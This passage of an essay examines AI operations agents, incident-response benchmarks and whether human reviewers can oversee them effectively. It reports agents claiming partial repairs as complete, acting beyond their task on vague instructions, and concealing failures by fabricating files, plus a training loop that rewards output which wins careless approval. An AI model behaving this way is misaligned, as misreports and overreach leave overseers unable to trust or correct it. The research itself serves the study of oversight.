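Incident-Arena compares models only with one another, while *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also compares automated systems with human database administrators. It uses 106 scenarios on PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, and counts a repair as safe if it works without breaking specified constraints. The administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best of eight automated systems.

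Over all 848 automated runs, the systems diagnosed the problem correctly in 32.7%, repaired it in 19.6% and repaired it safely in 12.4%. More than a third of the working repairs must therefore have broken a safety constraint. A reviewer who checked only whether the database was running again would have missed these violations.

Two of the eight systems were specialised database agents built on GPT-5.5, which is older than any of the OpenAI models in Incident-Arena. The gap may therefore have narrowed since July 2026, but it has probably not closed. *DiagDBench* (2026), a larger benchmark from November, still reports "persistent performance limitations" among database agents on its 454 test cases. It also supplies 6,940 training cases that developers could use to improve these agents.

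### From a correct diagnosis to a safe action

Agents that find the cause of a fault may still choose the wrong repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, planted 302 faults in a demonstration shop and gave the records to models from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families. The strongest versions, which could look up related material, named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when they correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of their repairs were invalid. For example, if a faulty Domain Name System rule cuts one service off from another, restarting the service is an invalid repair because it leaves the rule unchanged.

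The gap is partly due to how Qi and colleagues measured it. They also fed the correct diagnosis into a fixed table that assigns one repair to each type of fault, and the table's repairs were valid in 59.9% of cases, about the same as the best model's. A valid repair evidently requires more than the service and the type of fault; it also needs details such as which setting to restore. The models also had to answer from a fixed record, so they could not try a repair, see it fail and try another. When Qi and colleagues replayed one Qwen model's choices on a live system, 146 of the 302 were both valid and successful.

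Vague instructions cause a different kind of error. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 on 2,208 versions of 69 routine tasks, such as deleting an old release or silencing an alert. The versions varied in how clearly they identified the target, and all confirmations were switched off. Depending on the model and the program around it, agents acted on the wrong target or went beyond the task in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they took action. Over all runs, including the many in which agents did nothing or asked a question, the figure was 27.0% to 46.3%. Fu and colleagues cite the higher range as if it covered every run.

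The lower range is still high for work on live systems, and the pattern across tasks is more worrying than the average. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were right and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Wording that placed the task on a shared or production system made almost no difference, with agents acting in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of the low-risk ones. They also overreached most on tasks that involved shared controls such as traffic routing and monitoring, where a mistake can affect the most systems. A careful operator would slow down in those cases. Two of the three models are small, and stronger models may be more cautious.

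### Many faults at once

Most of these tests present one incident at a time. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, instead planted about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at any moment, and called on the agent every two minutes. The agent had to work out from a stream of alerts what was wrong and what to do first. It could earn a third of the credit for a fault by linking the right alerts to it, another third by locating the cause, and the last third by repairing it in time:

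$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{f=1}^{N}\frac{a_f + a_f b_f + a_f b_f c_f}{3}$$

N is the number of faults, and a, b and c are each 1 if the agent respectively linked fault f to alerts, located it or repaired it, and 0 otherwise. Attempting a forbidden operation would have halved the score, but no agent attempted one. An agent can get a respectable score without repairing anything. One called ORBIT scored 25.6 by linking 76.8% of the faults to alerts, although it located and repaired none.

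The best score was 41.3, for a system that groups alerts by fixed rules and makes one call to the Kimi K2.5 model each time to diagnose and plan. A runbook of fixed rules with no language model came second with 33.5. It repaired the largest share of faults, which was only 2.4%.

Those numbers probably understate what agents can do. Tian and colleagues tested only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of under $8 a run. Each fault lasted between four and twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it, whereas Google gives its engineers five minutes just to start work on an urgent alert. Without human results for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the failure is due to the agents. Tian and colleagues contrast these scores with those on SREGym, a benchmark with one fault at a time, where leading agents repaired up to 78.5% of faults. Much of the difference may come from overlapping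 faults, though the models also differed.

### Whether benchmarks understate or overstate deployed agents

All these tests may understate what deployed agents can do. Fu and colleagues designed their tasks around known weaknesses of leading models, so a pass rate of 64% does not mean that an agent would fail a third of ordinary incidents. Agents in a benchmark are also new to the system, while a deployed agent can draw on the company's code, past incidents and written procedures. Zhao and colleagues describe one system whose accuracy in locating faults rose from 35.5% to 64.0% when it followed standard procedures. A deployed agent can also ask for help. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, responded to instructions with a question in 44.5% of runs, but nobody was there to answer. The models are also improving quickly. On Incident-Arena, Claude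 Opus 5 passed 36% of trials and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54%.

There are equally good reasons to think success in a sandbox overstates what agents can do. Planted faults are usually simpler than real ones, which may interact or start in another company's systems. Some benchmarks count an incident as solved once the alert clears, so restarting the payment service would count as a solution. Agents may also reach the right answer without understanding the fault. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which agents named the correct service in 76.0% of cases but identified all the root causes in only 20.7%.

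The two objections apply to different uses. When an agent investigates and proposes a repair, an operator can supply missing context and reject a bad proposal, so the two together may do much better than the agent's score. An agent in Autonomous mode gets less of that help. For unattended work on unfamiliar faults, I expect even the better benchmark scores to be too high, but nobody has published a controlled comparison in production that would settle the question.

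### How far the first premise holds

Agents have taken over some incident investigation. AWS's agent starts investigating an alert without human prompting, decides which evidence to examine and proposes a cause. Microsoft's figures suggest that such work is already routine at the company, which is one of the largest infrastructure operators but also sells these agents.

The premise is weaker for changes to live systems. By default, both products require a person to approve a change to infrastructure, and the test results give companies good reason to keep that default. But Azure customers can turn the approval requirement off, and Microsoft's announcement does not show how many of its 35,000 incidents the agents handled in Autonomous mode. Engineers can also give a general coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex access to live systems and, as Ji and colleagues point out, set it to run without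 confirmation. Some decisions about changes have therefore passed to agents, but the share is unknown. Where approval is still required, effective oversight depends on whether the approver can tell a good repair from one that only clears the alert.

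## What effective human oversight requires

By default, the operations agents from AWS and Microsoft wait for a person's approval before they change infrastructure. The second premise of the oversight argument is that this person, whom engineers call a "human in the loop", cannot check agents effectively. That could be true even in a company that never skips an approval.

### In, on and out of the loop

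A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person decides. A person is on the loop if they watch the system act by itself and can intervene. People are out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can intervene. On the ten-level scale of automation, level 5 puts the person in the loop, level 6 on it and level 10 out of it. Level 7, where the computer acts and informs the person afterwards, is harder to place because it depends on whether the person can still undo the action.

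People use the terms loosely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) applies "human-in-the-loop" to someone who can review and steer an agent throughout its work, which other writers would call "on the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace "human-in-the-loop" to three fields: aviation, where the human was there to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the human was there to authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human was there to supply feedback for training.

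All these labels describe a person's position, which is a poor guide to whether the person would notice a bad action. Suppose the payment agent's next step is to restart the service with the unlimited cache. One operator, who is in the loop, gets the request on a phone during dinner and approves it within two seconds. Another, who is only on the loop, has the memory graph open, sees memory climbing again after the restart, stops the agent and rolls back the release. The second operator provides better oversight despite having the weaker position. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, also call someone "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what a system is doing, as the operator at dinner has despite being formally in the loop.

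### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that a person can reduce risk reliably only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change what the system does, or at least the effects of what it does. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. "Reject" would become a pseudo-option if an operations agent responded to a refusal by reaching the same result with another command.

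Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would cause. The knowledge doesn't have to be perfect; for example, an operator can stop a bad rollback without knowing why the model proposed it.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. This includes staying attentive. If a task is dull enough to make any normal person's mind wander, the overseer fails this condition through no fault of their own. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects this condition to giving overseers stimulating work and some autonomy.

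An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their proper weight. But an engineer whose manager judges them by how many incidents they close has a reason to approve any action that closes one.

A shortage of time reduces an overseer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, their power as well. All four conditions can be met to varying degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. Approving a change to a log's format requires less than approving the deletion of a customer database.

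Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An effective overseer is then a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. A company therefore cannot make someone responsible just by giving them the title of reviewer. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, is consistent with this. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than participants who had one.

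An older pair of conditions comes from the debate over "meaningful human control", which began with autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) calls them tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. A payment agent fails this test if it restarts a server full of unfinished payments because it considers only response time. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) similarly requires, for accountability, that somebody has both decisive control and informed understanding.

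The two accounts can lead to different judgments because Sterz and colleagues' four conditions apply to a particular overseer, while tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement of machines, designers and users. An agent whose behavior always fits the company's reasons satisfies tracking even if the engineer on duty is asleep and therefore not an effective overseer. The four conditions are more practical for judging a reviewer because a company can check each one. Tracking and tracing are better for finding mistakes made higher up, such as a manager giving the agent a goal that ignores failed payments.

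### Three hard cases

The table applies the four conditions to three arrangements that companies might count as human oversight.

| Overseer | Power | Knowledge | Self-control | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who approves every request | Full, since the agent waits | Within reach, but perhaps unused | Doubtful after many requests | Usually good, though refusing slows the work |
| Person told of a repair after it is done | Only over effects that can still be undone | Depends on the agent's report | Usually adequate | Usually good |
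| Manager who sees only another AI's summary | Can suspend the agent | Only what the summary includes | Usually adequate | Good, unless targets reward a quiet report |

An engineer who approves every request may still be attentive, since all the requests may be sound. A record of approvals therefore does not show whether the engineer would refuse a bad request. A company could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks dangerous. If the engineer approves that as well, the oversight is nominal, even though the engineer has complete power to refuse.

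Someone who learns of a repair only afterwards can't prevent it, but may be able to limit its consequences. A rollback can restore an old setting, for example, but can't recover payments lost in an unnecessary restart. Reporting repairs afterwards is therefore reasonable if they are small and reversible and the company can tolerate the worst that might happen before somebody reads the report. The reports must also be accurate. In Incident-Arena, agents that had repaired only some of a system's faults usually reported the repair as complete.

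The manager may be the weakest overseer even with more power than either of the others. If the agent widened a firewall rule to get a service working and the summary includes only the service's recovery, the manager has no reason to use that power. The summary is a second point at which details can be lost, and if both AIs run on the same model, they may misjudge the same thing. The manager could fix much of this by comparing some summaries with the original logs, or by having an engineer do it. Involving an engineer might also satisfy the tracing condition, which the manager alone probably would not.

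### How attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid that announced events requiring a response. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges caught 97% of them. Most students with the aid also followed a wrong recommendation that the gauges contradicted. An operator who accepts an agent's diagnosis without opening the memory graph makes the same mistake. Sterz and colleagues note that the tendency grows with the system's reliability, partly because it is rational to attend to other things when a machine is nearly always right.

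After enough requests, people stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. The largest test of this comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code traditionally asked users for permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

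Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why relatively fresh testers missed five commands in six. This may be partly because the code was not theirs and no real system was at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in a low figure. But even if operators on a live database did four times as well, they would still miss nearly half.

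Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what it means. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants choose driving routes at five levels of automation, from making every decision themselves to leaving all of them to an expert system. The expert system then failed, and participants had to continue alone. Those who had handed over the decisions had less situation awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. They had still perceived the information on the screen but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss mainly to the change from active work to passive watching. An operator who stops diagnosing incidents and starts approving an agent's diagnoses goes through the same change.

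*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found something similar in the supervision of a coding agent. In the experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or broken in a way that did not show. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, just as checking whether payments are fast again after a restart could not. Others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it, so more time alone would not have been enough for them.

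### How developers treat approval requests

Most of the evidence about people supervising agents concerns software developers, many of whom approve almost everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Careful review could produce the same rate if 97% of the commands were harmless and useful. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. People may pay more attention to a plan, which they can judge against what they wanted, than to an isolated command. But a plan is also a draft, and a user might reject it over a matter of taste.

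Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that an agent saves little time if it needs a click "every 10 seconds". Yet 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or obtain higher privileges, which is sensible if the request makes the danger clear.

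Requiring user approval sometimes fails to prevent harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run a short installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The sample includes only reported incidents, so it cannot show how often approval works.

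Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. That figure includes, for example, someone who skims requests for internet access but studies every deletion. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Of the developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approve some type without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. Developers working on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven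 types without close review more often than other developers.

Developers who were aware of incidents more often approved risky requests. People who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and receive more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers in general. Its most encouraging finding is that developers less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings if they inspected diffs, line-by-line comparisons of old and new files that give reviewers something concrete to check.

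Others argue that oversight is changing rather than disappearing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary, or from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

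The higher interruption rate shows that experienced users still supervise their agents, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely watched agents work. Instead, they set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed the result. During that review, several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. In Wu and colleagues' later survey, 57% of developers reported watching the output and stepping in when needed. Watching may have become more common between the two studies, or respondents may remember watching more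 closely than they did.

### How many changes a team can review

Attention is also limited in a way that no amount of motivation can remove. Suppose a company's agents propose 400 changes a day, and six reviewers can each spend four hours a day on them. The time available for each change is

$$\frac{6 \times 4 \times 60}{400} = 3.6 \text{ minutes.}$$

That may be plenty for a new alarm threshold, but it is very little for a change to a firewall or a database schema. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the team can complete 96 a day and has to leave 304 waiting or unread. Reviewing all 400 properly would take 100 hours a day, or 25 reviewers, and the company would need 50 if the agents' output doubled. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write.

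The team could look at every change briefly or review about a quarter of them properly, but neither choice works well. If a 15-minute review catches 80% of harmful changes and a 3.6-minute glance catches 20%, glancing at everything catches 20% of the harmful changes. Properly reviewing 96 changes picked at random, or 24% of the total, catches about 19% of all harmful changes. These detection rates are invented, though the Anthropic experiment suggests that 20% is not too low for a quick approval. The second policy can look much worse in an audit because most changes go live unread, but it protects the system about equally well.

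Sorting the changes by risk works much better. If the company can identify 320 of the 400 as routine and reversible, the team has the 20 hours needed to review the other 80 properly. Even if the sorting puts a quarter of the harmful changes in the routine pile, the reviewers see the other three quarters and catch 80% of those, or 60% of all the harmful changes. That is three times as many for no extra work. But much of the safety then depends on the sorting, and if another AI does it, somebody has to oversee that AI as well.

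The calculation also assumes that changes arrive evenly through the day. In an outage they come in a burst, and every minute of review prolongs the failure. An operator choosing between a 15-minute review and a stopped payment service is under heavy pressure to approve. But reviewers may save time when an agent proposes the same small change to 50 servers, because one careful review can cover all of them.

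### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human review can do harm if reviewers catch few errors. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found two flaws. The first is that the available evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them. The second follows from the first, because the policies let agencies use algorithms they could not otherwise justify, on the assumption that reviewers will catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the reviewer is also a convenient person to blame, which shifts attention away from the officials who chose the algorithm.

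Similarly, suppose a security team would never let an agent change firewall rules by itself, but agrees to use one once the vendor adds an approval step. The requests go to the six reviewers, who have 3.6 minutes for each request. If they catch one bad change in five, the other four go through, and the company would have avoided those by keeping the agent away from the firewall.

Green's remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. Before putting an algorithm into service, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine that justification. Companies that run private infrastructure face no equivalent public review, although customers and regulators might provide part of it.

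His second point applies when the promise of review persuades people to grant powers they would otherwise have withheld. If the company was going to give the agent access to the firewall anyway, a reviewer who catches one bad change in five is an improvement. The objection is strongest against rules that can be met just by having a person present. Sterz and colleagues reply in part by setting out conditions for effective oversight that can be written into a rule. An arrangement that gives reviewers no knowledge or no real choice would fail those conditions, and so could not serve as an excuse. That reply works only if somebody checks whether the conditions are met. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, but finding out whether a given reviewer does so takes measurements, such as planting errors to see if the reviewer catches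 them.

### When a person and an AI do worse together

Adding a person to an AI system does not always improve the results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, tended to show gains. When the person outperformed the AI, the pair tended to beat both, but when the AI outperformed the person, adding the person tended to make the results worse. This may be because someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

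How human and automated review are combined also matters. Auto mode, the feature for which Anthropic ran its study, uses a second AI program, called a classifier, to check each command and block dangerous ones. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers blocked only six that it had let through. If either could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so the testers would have done no harm but added almost nothing.

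Giving a person the final decision can let through more unauthorized actions than having a model refuse whatever it would otherwise refer to them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. For another group, a model handled eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. That group approved 46% of the seven. Refusing every referred action would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked three of the eleven actions that the task required. Reducing the number of requests from 18 to ten did not make people noticeably stricter, which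 suggests that fatigue was not the main problem. Some participants may have wanted the extra help, since over 80% in both groups approved a telephone call to the airport to confirm a flight.

There are two good replies to the pessimistic reading. First, average performance is the wrong measure if the reviewer's purpose is to prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who rejects ten good changes and stops the deletion of one production database lowers the combined accuracy of human and AI but may still be worth having. Second, designers can divide the work between them better. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers with a chosen probability of including the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system proceeds alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this makes the combined decisions more accurate than letting the person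 choose freely.

People may also still outperform AI agents in operations. The database administrators in Chen and colleagues' tests safely repaired far more faults than the best automated system. If the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data holds there, administrators and agents should currently do better together than either would alone. However, those administrators were repairing faults themselves, which is a different task from judging someone else's repair. The advantage of pairing could also disappear as agents improve or operators get less practice. Anthropic argues for automatic checks but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

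None of these experiments tested experienced operators on a set of infrastructure changes that included known errors. The second premise is well supported for people who quickly approve a stream of individual commands, but it remains open for operators who review a few dozen consequential changes a day, could make those changes themselves, and have time to check the logs before deciding.

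## How automation can remove the people able to oversee it

People usually learn to tell a good repair from a bad one by making repairs. According to the third premise of the oversight argument, fewer people will have that skill once agents do the repairing. Operators who are out of practice can regain the skill by practising, but a company that has trained no newcomers for several years has a harder problem, which it may not notice until its experienced people leave.

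### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controls do most of the work and a person stands by for emergencies. It argues that when designers try to remove human operators because they think them unreliable, the designers' own mistakes can become a major source of trouble, and people are left with whatever tasks the designers could not automate. These usually include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

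Taking over from an automated system requires practice, which the automation has removed. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After enough time spent only monitoring, the expert may perform like a beginner. Operators also get worse at diagnosing problems, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they build up this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing whether it worked. They also need to know what the process has been doing lately. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but somebody summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. People take over mainly when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and they have had less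 practice.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" when a company has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, since the person monitoring it has no good way to judge those decisions.

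These problems may take a generation to appear. The first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. A company could run a plant well for ten years and wrongly conclude that monitoring is enough. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, since they give people the least practice.

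Bainbridge's paper is a short argument from earlier studies rather than an experiment. Its points about diagnosis apply to information infrastructure much better than its points about physical control, which has no close equivalent in typing commands. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) notes that an engineer who has seen a type of fault before recognises the symptoms and checks the likely cause directly, while a newcomer must reason from first principles. In the payment incident, someone who had once dealt with an unlimited cache would probably look at the memory graph before restarting anything.

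Bainbridge also observed that people who handle frequent alarms stay experienced. By that reasoning, an agent that often needs help erodes operators' skills less than one that rarely does. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes the second kind in network operations, where incidents move from supervised to fully autonomous handling as written procedures prove reliable. Engineers are left to concentrate on new kinds of failure. This may improve the job for experts, but routine incidents are also where beginners learn. A beginner who has never handled one would have to start with the faults that no procedure covers.

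### How supervising agents could weaken the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents. People who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations or doubt an answer, so they get worse at all three. Those who use agents for unfamiliar work may never develop these skills. Experts are also at risk, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a new programming language. Approval fatigue can set in within a single session, whereas this loss of skill would take months or years, and a night's rest would not reverse it.

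The paper's slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", somewhat overstates its argument, which attributes most of the harm to the hands-on practice operators lose when they oversee instead. An operator who reviews an agent's work in the morning and repairs systems by hand in the afternoon might lose very little skill. The paper presents no new experiment and relies on research from other fields, developers' own reports and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is weak evidence about incident response.

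Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that Bainbridge had no reason to consider, because the controllers in a 1983 plant did not learn from the people watching them. It has four steps:

1. A tired or unpractised reviewer approves a plan because the explanation reads well.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success when training or evaluating the next version of the agent.
3. Training then favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries, simplified plans and fewer interruptions.
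4. Reviewers find mistakes harder to spot in such output, and their judgement weakens further.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer measures approval but wants correct, well-examined actions. It can be worse if a model learns which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite tests in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or replacing sources they could not reach.

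The loop depends heavily on its second step. A developer could instead reward an operations agent when a service stays healthy after a restart, which is roughly what Incident-Arena's safety gate checks. The agent would then learn nothing from a careless approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how well people review. They describe the loop as a possibility and do not measure how often it occurs.

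One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise one action in a long plan already under way. This difference explains why adapting to agents would be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code, who interrupt it more often than beginners do, may have adapted already.

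### Evidence that skills fade or fail to form

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in a *Lancet* journal, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen during a colonoscopy, to help doctors find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. The researchers examined only colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

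*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the procedures were not randomly assigned, and a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could account for part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for a skill to fade. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they were used to AI assistance, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway with a design better suited to the question.

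Evidence on how people learn with AI is closer to operators' work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for Anthropic, of 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All used Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can see that code is wrong and explain why. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

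The results seem to have depended heavily on how engineers used the assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more curious to begin with. The trial was small and tested people soon after a short exercise. It shows that AI can interfere with learning something new, which is different from experts losing what they already know. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

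*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a smaller gap with logic puzzles. After the AI was taken away, people who had asked it for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the comparison does not by itself show that the help caused the gap.

Together, these studies make it plausible that an engineer who lets an agent diagnose every incident will learn less from each one. But none of them involved operators repairing live systems, and they do not show how fast an experienced operator's skill would fade or how much occasional practice would preserve it.

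### Entry-level hiring in software and IT

Newcomers cannot learn the work without getting a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After adjusting for shocks that affected whole firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

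The gap has since widened. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August update, uses a simpler measure, the percentage by which employment of exposed young workers falls short of what it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. About half of the shortfall comes from an 11% fall in employment in the more exposed occupations, and the rest from 10% growth in the others. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, the pattern that would eventually cause a shortage of experts.

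The same update distinguishes codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Employment fell among young workers in jobs that depend on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge. If that pattern continues, employers will want more experienced workers while giving fewer people the chance to gain that experience.

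Software follows the general pattern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows that employment has fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software job listings rose by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers fell by 20%.

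It is much less clear that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the gap also emerged before generative AI was widely used. With the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that earlier declines probably had other causes.

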